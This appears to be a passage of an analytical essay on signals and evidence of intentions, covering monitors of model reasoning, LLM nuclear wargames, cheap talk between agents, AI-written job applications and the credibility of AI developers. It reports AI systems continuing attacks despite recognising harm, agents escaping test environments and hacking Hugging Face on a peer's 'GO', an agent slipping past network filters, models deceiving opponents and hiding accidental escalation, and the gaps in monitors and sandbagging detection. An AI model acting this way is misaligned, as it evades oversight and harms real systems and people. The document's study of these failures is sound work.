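
By late 2026, a model's written reasoning was still one of the best sources of evidence about why it acted as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they could not have understood the incident at all without it, but they also found two weaknesses in this evidence.

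In the replayed incident, only 11–57% of the runs that continued the attack, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that checked the reasoning only for a knowing choice to do harm would have missed many of the attacks.

A model's reasoning can also be sincere but wrong. Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated, and a monitor that accepted this would have concluded that the model was doing its assigned exercise. Anthropic found that, for this reason, one of its own monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident. Similarly, an intercepted letter may reveal what a minister believes without showing that the belief is true or that he reached it honestly. A monitor would do better to check the model's claims against the evidence the model had, as the institute's researchers did with the coding assistant's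 file.

Evaluation awareness further weakens the comparison with an intercepted letter. A model that writes that it may be in an alignment test may also suspect that somebody will read its reasoning. The reasoning could still be accurate, but a reader can no longer assume the model wrote it without an audience in mind.

### Internal activity

A model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text, is a more promising index in one respect. It produces everything the model writes and does, so it has the causal link to behaviour that biologists require of an index. A model can omit a suspicion from its written reasoning, but if the suspicion affects its choice, some of its internal activity must carry that influence.

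People need a tool to translate these numbers, and the tool can be wrong even though the activity is real. In Anthropic's measurements of evaluation awareness, a score of 6 is therefore a judgement about an index. It could be wrong if the investigator misinterprets the readouts or if the scoring model misjudges whether the awareness shaped a choice.

Researchers can check such tools on models whose hidden characteristics they already know. In an auditing game, one team creates models with a hidden characteristic and another tries to detect it. UK AISI used such a game in late 2025 to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. These games let researchers estimate a tool's likelihood ratio, which is rarely possible with ordinary models because nobody knows their type. But a tool that finds a characteristic researchers put there may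 not find one that arose by itself.

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and a tool flags 90% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000. A company could use the flags to choose which 1% of transcripts to examine more closely, but it could not safely treat every flag as proof of misconduct.

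## Simulations in which AI models judge another actor's intentions

AI models also act as observers. Software agents built on language models read advertisements, advice and computer code from strangers, and defence ministries are exploring AI for analysing crises. If these models weigh deliberate signals differently from people, an official and the model used to brief him might reach different conclusions about whether a display is reassuring.

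### Announcements and actions in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model first rated how well its opponent's words and actions had matched, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an action and separately chose what it would actually do. It picked both from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option, but the models saw only the descriptions. A formal protest scored 3, all-out conventional war 100, a tactical nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. An action counted as matching its announcement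 if their scores were less than 50 points apart.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the announcement | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Opponents rated its announcements highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Opponents rated them not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |

The opponents' ratings followed the record fairly well. Opponents rated GPT-5.2 highly credible 43% of the time on following through on its stated aims in games without a deadline, and 67% of the time in games with one, where it fought much harder. Claude's rating was almost the same in both (46% and 47%), and Gemini's was lower with a deadline (23%, against 31%). These are averages over different games, so they don't show that any one opponent changed its assessment.

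Payne concludes that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at the bottom of the ladder, but 70% of its middle-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further than it had announced. Part of this pattern comes from how the study measures a match. A model that announced a protest and then sent troops across the border would count as keeping its word, because those options are only 47 points apart, whereas any step up from an announced nuclear option counts as going further than announced. Sorting the results by the action taken also contributes to the pattern. Even a model that chose its announcements and actions at random would mostly exceed its announcements when it took its most extreme actions, because few announcements could be higher.

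Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended. There were 46 such accidents. No model ever told its opponent about one, although the game prompted it to consider doing so, and opponents took the accidents as deliberate. Payne's figures imply that models' actions went well beyond their announcements about 105 times. In one game, he lists an accidental all-out attack as the model's action. If his totals count accidents the same way, as many as two-fifths of these apparent deceptions may have been accidents.

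That accidental attack ended a game in which GPT-5.2 had been restrained for 18 turns. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but used only conventional forces. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's "consistent pattern of 'say-do' gaps" and predicted another conventional move. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint, but GPT-5.2 had honestly announced the action it chose on that last turn.

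Gemini could not have heeded the announcement anyway, because each model saw its opponent's announcement only on the next turn, together with the opponent's action. This is how the detailed procedure in Payne's paper works, although another passage describes announcements as communication within the turn. The models therefore never had to decide whether to believe an announcement before seeing the action. They judged each other from a record of past statements and actions, which is closer to an intelligence analyst's task than to that of a leader who has just received an assurance.

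The game also provides little evidence about reassurance. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, so no opponent had to interpret a concession. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 did convince opponents that it would hold back, but it lost all four that it played against other models. Convincing an observer of peaceful intentions helps an actor only if the observer also gains from peace. In this game, territory went to whichever side acted more aggressively, so an opponent that expected GPT-5.2 to hold back had a strong reason to act more aggressively itself.

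### Advice and spying

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests more cleanly whether models discount deliberate signals. It adapts a game that psychologists had used with people. Two players each look at a picture of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more are blue. The first player gets an easier picture with the same answer. The second makes a guess, sees a number from the first player and may then revise the guess. Sometimes this number is advice, which the first player knows the second may read and which need not be honest. At other times the second player "spies" the first player's actual answer.

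In Jervis's terms, the spied answer is an index and the advice is a signal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards spied answers than towards advice. People did too, but only slightly, moving 37% of the way towards a spied answer and 34% of the way towards advice. The models also gave more weight to the other player's number when the two players shared the reward than when they competed for it, and this difference in incentives affected the models more than it affected people.

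When the models reasoned in writing first, they usually moved more than 60% of the way toward the other player's answer. Wu and colleagues see this as too much trust. But it may have been sensible, because the other player had an easier picture and the models' first guesses were right only 16–43% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

In a second experiment, a model judged a product that somebody had recommended, such as a credit card. The recommender ranged from a stranger to a romantic partner and stood to earn between nothing and $1,000. The researchers asked the model how much it trusted each recommender and how much the payment would matter to that person, then calculated how highly a rational listener with those views would rate the product. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with these predictions, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

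The third experiment used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos. The correlations were all below 0.2, and several were close to zero. Reminding the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to only 0.31. The models could reason about motives when a short story described them, but made little use of this ability with real sales pitches. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline, because every YouTube channel was being paid. Incentives therefore varied less, and even a careful judge's ratings would tend to correlate less with them.

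### Advice that models can see is bad

Newer models show a similar weakness when they have to act. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best offer among listings that included a scam, and picking the code change that would fix a security flaw. Another model, secretly instructed either to help or to mislead, offered suggestions.

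Without advice, the models solved about 70% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this by about 20 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 41. When asked to rate the suggested action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), the models gave malicious suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. They could usually tell that the advice was bad, but often followed it. Mythos 5 similarly said that an attack would harm a real developer and then continued it.

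Telling the models that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 points. A more elaborate remedy recovered 36. In it, the model chooses an action without seeing the advice, a separate query rates the suggested action, and that rating is used to update a trust score for the adviser. But both remedies lowered performance by about 16 or 17 points when the advice was good.

In the second remedy, trust in the adviser starts at 0.5, and the system overrides the model's own choice only if trust exceeds the model's estimated success rate. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, a suggestion rated 0.54 raises trust only to about 0.57, which is too low to override the model's choice. In tasks with a single decision, the system therefore protects the model largely by ignoring the adviser, so it discards honest advice too.

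One agent's message has also changed another's conduct outside the laboratory. Robinson and colleagues recount a July 2026 incident in which internal OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another then wrote "GO" on a message board the agents had improvised, and the first treated this as authorisation and ran the code. Any agent could have written that message, so it was no evidence that anyone with authority had approved the attack.

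### Cheap talk between models

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that costless messages convey no information in a conflict where every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate. Even a tiny difference in cost between the types lets messages convey some information, as Spence's condition would suggest. According to *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), however, people in experiments often reveal more than theory predicts when their interests conflict with the receiver's.

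*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open models in 19,200 ten-round pairings. In half of these, the players exchanged a one-sentence message before each move. Players switched between their two options 19% of the time with messages, compared with 64% without them. They also cooperated with each other more often when they exchanged messages.

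The messages may have helped mainly by giving the models a plan to stick to, rather than by making them believe each other's promises. If messages worked by revealing intentions, they should matter most in a game like Stag Hunt, where each player wants to cooperate only if the other will, and least in Harmony, where cooperating is always best. But messages reduced switching by 39 percentage points in Stag Hunt and 44 in Harmony. Without messages, one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, changed its move at every opportunity in 92% of its runs, even though this made little sense in any of the games.

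Believing such messages can be a mistake. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises when doing so is in their interest.

How closely a model follows theory also depends on the test. In *Information Bargaining* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 was one of only two models out of five that tracked theoretical results closely enough to pass the researchers' check. In Wu and colleagues' recommendation experiment, the same model followed the rational prediction fairly well as the customer (a correlation of 0.79) but not at all as the adviser (−0.14).

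Messages were free to send in all these experiments, so the results do not show whether models give more weight to a signal that cost the sender something. Researchers could test this by having models play Quek's game, in which people responded only weakly to whether the sender had paid to make a threat.

### Agents that read each other's code

Programs can offer their own code as evidence of how they will act, which people cannot do. In the open-source games described in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. The players exchange code beforehand, and each program receives the other's code as an input, so it can base its move on that code. The language models in this study wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it.

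In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two programs that tried to predict each other by running each other's code could run forever, since each would have to simulate the other simulating it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that use proofs instead. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects.

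Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs proof about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that when a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both copies cooperate". If a short enough proof of it existed, each copy would find that proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, such a proof does exist, and both copies cooperate when they find it. In this case, the regress that Goffman described ends with both sides correctly trusting each other.

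Code seems an ideal index because it produces the behaviour. It is also displayed deliberately, but this doesn't make it less reliable. A hostile program can't pass DupocBot's check by imitating a cooperative one, because any program that passes will cooperate in that round.

The proofs in the 2026 paper are themselves evidence of this kind. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines, but readers don't need to trust the agents, because a program called Lean checks every step. Human authors designed the definitions and statements. Lean cannot check whether these describe the intended problem, so a valid proof can still be about the wrong thing.

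In such games, a referee runs the code that the players submitted. Outside them, an observer has to judge whether the code it has been shown is the code that will run. A government could show a rival the software of its missile defences and install a different version the next day. The 2026 paper includes a program for partly transparent settings, which holds several weighted hypotheses about the opponent's code and takes a vote among them. The program can therefore act under uncertainty, but somebody still has to supply the weights, and a deceiver will try to influence them.

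The reader also has to understand the code. DupocBot will defect against a cooperative program if the proof that the program will cooperate is too long for it to find. A cruder reader could make the opposite mistake, such as trusting any program that contains a comment promising to cooperate. Large language models are even harder to understand, because their behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. And even a reader that fully understands a program learns only what it will do in this game, not what its owner will submit next time.

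### Can outsiders read a state that uses AI?

Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* argues that automation in war and intelligence could weaken states' ability to send and recognise signals. If a commander orders a ship to turn back, a rival can treat the order as evidence of what the government wants. If software turns the ship back, the rival also has to consider whether the government knew about the decision and whether the software was working as intended.

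Just Security cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of accidents caused by AI than of human error, partly because they want to punish the rival for delegating lethal decisions to a machine. Payne cites experimental work in which delegation may also make nuclear threats more credible, since automating a threat leaves less to human control and so is a way of tying one's hands. This added credibility does not easily extend to reassurance, because a rival has little reason to feel safer knowing that a machine might retaliate.

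*Algorithmic Stability*, from the American security think tank CSIS, takes a more moderate view, predicting that human decisions will remain central to strategy and crisis management. Gaps in what a state knows about its adversary's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once the two sides are already fighting below the nuclear level.

The reply to these worries is that machines can be inspected. An inspector could run a copy of a military AI system through a simulated crisis a thousand times to see how often it would fight, which nobody could have done with Khrushchev and the Berlin crisis. So far, this is more a possibility than a working method. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical arms control agreement between two countries that each rely on their own AI model, and notes that no current method can verify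 whether an advanced model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

Payne's games show how an inspection could mislead. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. An inspector who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it fairly restrained. The model might also behave better if it detected that it was being inspected. Even a government that means no harm has a reason to refuse such tests, because a rival that can rehearse against the government's system can look for ways to beat it.

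Inspection would be more useful for narrow questions than for broad ones. Two governments could perhaps agree to show each other that a particular system cannot launch a weapon without a human order, and inspectors could check the physical connections as well as the software. This would give each side some protection against an accident, but it would not reveal what order the humans intend to give.

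### Learning from simulated crises

Simulations let researchers repeat a crisis, change one detail and read reasoning that a real government would keep secret. But they provide limited evidence about human leaders. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that wargames between language models provide data about language models, not about the people who would make decisions in a nuclear crisis.

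The models' training data may also explain their aggression. The published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down. Governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on adversaries believing it, while private doubts seldom reach the training data. In Jervis's terms, the models have learned about nuclear powers largely from those powers' signals. A model that reasons like Schelling in Payne's game is therefore weak evidence that Schelling was right, because his work was probably in its training data.

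The instructions can also shape the results. The game's profile of one leader called him unpredictable and gave his decision style as "Intuitive with bravado". Gemini used the same phrase for its own style and described its unpredictability as a tool, which Payne compares to Nixon's "madman theory". Payne points out that each model kept its distinctive behaviour whichever country it led. This is good evidence that the profiles did not determine everything, though all the models also read scenarios that warned them about the consequences of looking weak.

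Smaller changes can also matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites studies in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions, and one in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs by the model's maker and version. Payne's 21 games were too few to test most of these possibilities.

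These limits matter less when the question is how AI observers themselves behave. In Robinson and colleagues' shopping task, an agent that follows a scammer's advice makes the kind of mistake it could make for a real customer. The models in that study were about two years newer than those in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but they still often acted on deliberate advice without using their own judgement of it.

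## Field records from job applications and AI developers

Until a few years ago, a worker had to read the job description and write something about it to tailor an application. Language models can now do both in seconds. Online job platforms keep records of applications and hiring decisions, so researchers could see how employers responded when tailoring, a signal that used to take effort, began to take almost no effort.

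### When tailored applications became cheap

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications they received. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, partway through this period.

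To measure tailoring, the study used a language model to mark proposals against the job description on nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. Five questions concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood the task, and these counted double. The other four concerned general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The final score ran from 0 to 18. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got zero on the five tailoring questions, so a polished letter pasted into many applications scored badly. In a small check, the model's marks matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' marks matched each other.

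The researchers also estimated workers' effort from the time between their first click on the job post and their application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half. Workers who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could see the proposal but not the time spent, so the proposal worked much like education in Spence's model.

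| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped a worker as much as a typical (one standard deviation) rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Higher score predicted a five-star job | Yes | No |
| More time spent predicted a five-star job | Yes | Yes |

In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, and those that workers had spent more time on scored lower. Careful workers were still better workers in 2024, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals.

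Employers still rewarded tailoring somewhat, so they may have discounted it too little. The evidence is imperfect, because researchers can see how well a job went only if the worker was hired. A worker who got the job despite a generic proposal may have had some other strength that the employer noticed.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. They fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT and removed the proposals from the model. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, and without a way to show their ability they lost jobs to cheaper competitors. Average wages fell by 5%, which roughly offset employers' losses from hiring weaker workers.

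Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website in the first five months after the AI tool arrived. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, the number of important words a letter shared with the job post. The link between tailoring and whether an employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. It fell by about half among employers who had hired in the same fields in the three months before the launch, and by just over a quarter among those who had not.

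Employers also discounted letters written without the tool. The link fell by 36% for those letters, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some of those letters may have been written with ChatGPT, whose use the researchers could not observe. But workers who wrote a careful letter without AI could not prove it, and probably got less credit for it than before. Employers relied more on workers' past ratings on the site, which became 22% more strongly linked to being contacted. Ratings are harder to fake than letters, but new workers don't have any.

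Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. This does not contradict the simulation, because the simulation removed the signal entirely, while the tool wrote only about 17% of letters in those months. Cui and colleagues also did not estimate the ability of the hired workers. The figures of 19% and 14% are best read as estimates of what employers stand to lose if written proposals become worthless, not of what had already happened.

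### What AI developers have offered as evidence

A developer can publish a set of ethical principles almost as easily as a freelancer can generate a cover letter. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that such statements cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. They would do so only if developers who made them reliably behaved better than developers who didn't. If every developer adopts similar principles, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the principles give observers no evidence about later conduct.

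Rosenstock also warns against treating a misleading signal as proof of bad faith. A company may publish principles sincerely and then fail to follow them because its rivals don't. The most informative practices may also be too expensive for a company that has to compete. She therefore asks whether observers should design new signals or look for evidence that developers already produce in their work. Such evidence is close to Jervis's idea of an index, although it becomes staged once developers know that observers are using it.

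CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for a Georgetown University research centre, looked for signals that cost more than words. It applied to AI the same four kinds of cost that Quek tested on survey respondents:

| Kind of cost | Examples from AI |
|---|---|
| Tied hands | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | Large investments in testing facilities; licensing and registration requirements |
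| Instalment | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

All of these burden a developer, but they would be informative only if they burdened an untrustworthy developer more than a trustworthy one, and that is less clear. Interpretable models, for instance, are easier to debug and to sell to cautious customers, so a developer with no interest in safety might also pay for them. A licensing requirement imposes much the same burden on every developer, so an observer learns more from it about the government that introduced it than about the developers.

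CSET also notes that companies and governments may understand a signal's costs differently, and that a signal can have costs its sender did not intend. For example, when the United States promotes AI that respects democratic values, it risks alienating partners who do not share those values and being accused of hypocrisy.

One of the report's examples, Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product, became part of a fight over who would run OpenAI. The report counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost and took the delay as a sign that the company was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off.

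Toner was also one of OpenAI's six board members. *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Star-Advertiser, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called her to say that the paper "could cause problems". The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's data collection at the time. Toner replied that the paper was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board. Altman later told OpenAI's executives by email that he had reprimanded her.

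Accounts differ on what Altman did next. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), Toner accuses him of lying to other board members to get her removed. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* reports Altman's view that he was "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within five days, and Toner left the board. She has described the episode over the paper as part of a longer pattern of dishonesty, so it was not the only cause of the dismissal.

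Toner and Altman were worried about different readers. Toner had written an analysis for policymakers, but a signal can reach an audience it was not meant for, and an investigator could take the same passage as a director's criticism of her own company.

The quarrel did not settle whether the delay was good evidence about Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell from a late release whether a company is holding back a finished product or still working on it. Even a sincere delay shows only what the company was willing to give up at that time. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, on a later change in Anthropic's safety policy. She said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. On her reading, the caution had been a performance from the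 start. But a sincere company might have made the same change under growing competitive pressure, so the change alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### A pause, a lawsuit and a promise of audits

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network filters and reached the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident. The company stopped the affected training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and run further tests. The pause ended on 1 October.

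OpenAI lost less than two weeks of research time to the pause, while its competitors kept working. Stopping the affected run is weak evidence of good intentions, because a developer that cared only about its liability would also stop a run that had escaped its controls. Halting everything else is better evidence, since a careless developer would have been more tempted to fix the filter and carry on. OpenAI also admitted that its safety case rested on the false assumption that the model could not reach the internet. Companies seldom volunteer such information unless they expect it to come out anyway.

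Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the training pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down, and this was OpenAI's second halt in three months. A sceptic could therefore see the pause as a response to bad publicity.

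Outsiders could check parts of the story about the government websites. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that nobody had accessed its nonpublic information, and Transluce, an independent evaluator, reported an attempted hack of an Education Department site that OpenAI had not confirmed. But the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that training had paused, and OpenAI also decided when its conditions for restarting had been met.

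The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for the whole industry to slow down. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

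An AI company loses almost nothing by calling for a slowdown, unless the call leads to a lawsuit. Slowing down alone would be fairly strong evidence that the company takes the danger seriously, because it would lose ground to its rivals. A joint slowdown might be safer for the public, but each company loses much less, so it is weaker evidence about any one company's motives. It can also look to outsiders like a cartel restricting supply.

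The lawsuit's claims are unproven, but the case could produce better evidence than the speeches did, because American courts can order companies to hand over internal messages. Messages that executives did not expect anyone else to read would support their public account if they had discussed the dangers of their models there, but the subscribers' account would look more likely if they had discussed prices and market share instead.

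On 3 December, the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters named them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. All six made the same promise, so it does not help an observer tell them apart. The audits might help if the auditors can examine what matters and are free to report what they find.

In December it was too early to judge either. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An audit costs money and may expose embarrassing failures, but a careless company might still sign if it expected a lenient auditor or simply wanted to stay on good terms with the government.

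There is little public evidence about whether anyone with influence believed these displays. After the pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", but he was stating policy, not judging OpenAI's sincerity. Yarhi-Milo could use declassified papers, and Freelancer.com's records at least show which applicants employers chose. No comparable record shows what regulators, rival companies or foreign governments privately concluded about the AI developers.

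### Replacing promises with evidence

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that developers and governments need to give outsiders evidence they can check. Outsiders should be able to confirm, for example, that a developer's account of its risks is complete and accurate, and that they would see signs of any harmful change of plan early enough to act. He expects that without such evidence, each competitor will cut corners because it assumes the others are.

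His proposals would give observers several kinds of evidence:

- Outside auditors would confirm specific claims without publishing everything they had seen.
- Governments would track computing power, so that a developer could not show inspectors a harmless project while running a dangerous one elsewhere.
- Employees anywhere in the world could earn a reward for exposing false claims.
- Companies and governments would run public trials of these methods, as the United States and the Soviet Union once did with ways of detecting underground nuclear tests.

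A company might show its auditor a different model from the one it uses, and rewards for whistleblowers would address this weakness in audits. An employee who knows about the switch is not part of what the company shows the auditor and may have reason to expose it. But companies can make speaking out expensive. Hetzner describes exit agreements under which OpenAI employees stood to lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher there, gave up his shares to avoid being bound by such an agreement. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have existed.

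Kokotajlo's sacrifice made his criticism more credible, because few people would give up so much to spread a story they did not believe. A reward would encourage more employees to come forward, but it would also give observers a reason to doubt them. Brundage himself warns that people might create misconduct in order to report it. A government offering rewards would do better to pay for documents and other evidence it can verify than for testimony alone.

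Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the much harder problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it overwhelming power. Adversaries who feared such a threat might attack first. Good behaviour before the United States gains that power offers limited reassurance, as with the rising states that Yoder discusses. American leaders may also change, or change their minds once domination becomes possible.

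Public promises of restraint have the same problem. Voters may again fail to enforce them, and a defeated rival might have no later chance to retaliate. A promise would be credible only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded what an aggressive government expected to gain.

Patell and Guest therefore also discuss what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make such an attack very difficult or impossible. Such a guarantee would not need to reveal what American leaders wanted. It resembles a government showing that its army has no bridging equipment, except that the inability would have to last. The measures that might work best are also the most speculative, partly because they depend on technology that does not exist yet.

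Incomplete reassurance could still prevent a war. Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can provide overwhelming power, a 50% chance that, if so, the United States will get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it against them. Multiplying these gives an overall danger of 6%. If the adversary would strike first only when the danger exceeded 5%, evidence that lowered the last figure from 40% to 30% would prevent the strike by reducing the overall danger to 4.5%.

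The main objection to all these proposals is that the evidence that would reassure an observer may also help a competitor, a thief or an enemy. Brundage acknowledges that showing a system to be harmless may compromise security, privacy or trade secrets, and CSET describes a similar conflict between openness and security. Honest developers therefore also have a reason to refuse inspection, so a refusal is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems. Saddam Hussein had a comparable reason to leave doubt about his weapons, because Iran was watching.

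Inspectors have dealt with this problem at chemical factories, where they check for weapons production under rules that protect the owners' trade secrets. An auditor could similarly confirm that an AI developer has a particular safeguard in place without revealing how the model works. The public would have to trust the auditor as well as the developer, and would want to know who chose and paid the auditor.

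Brundage also suggests that the two sides could exchange information in small steps, each sharing more as the other does. This limits what an honest developer loses if the other side cheats. But a dishonest developer can easily cooperate until the information starts to matter.
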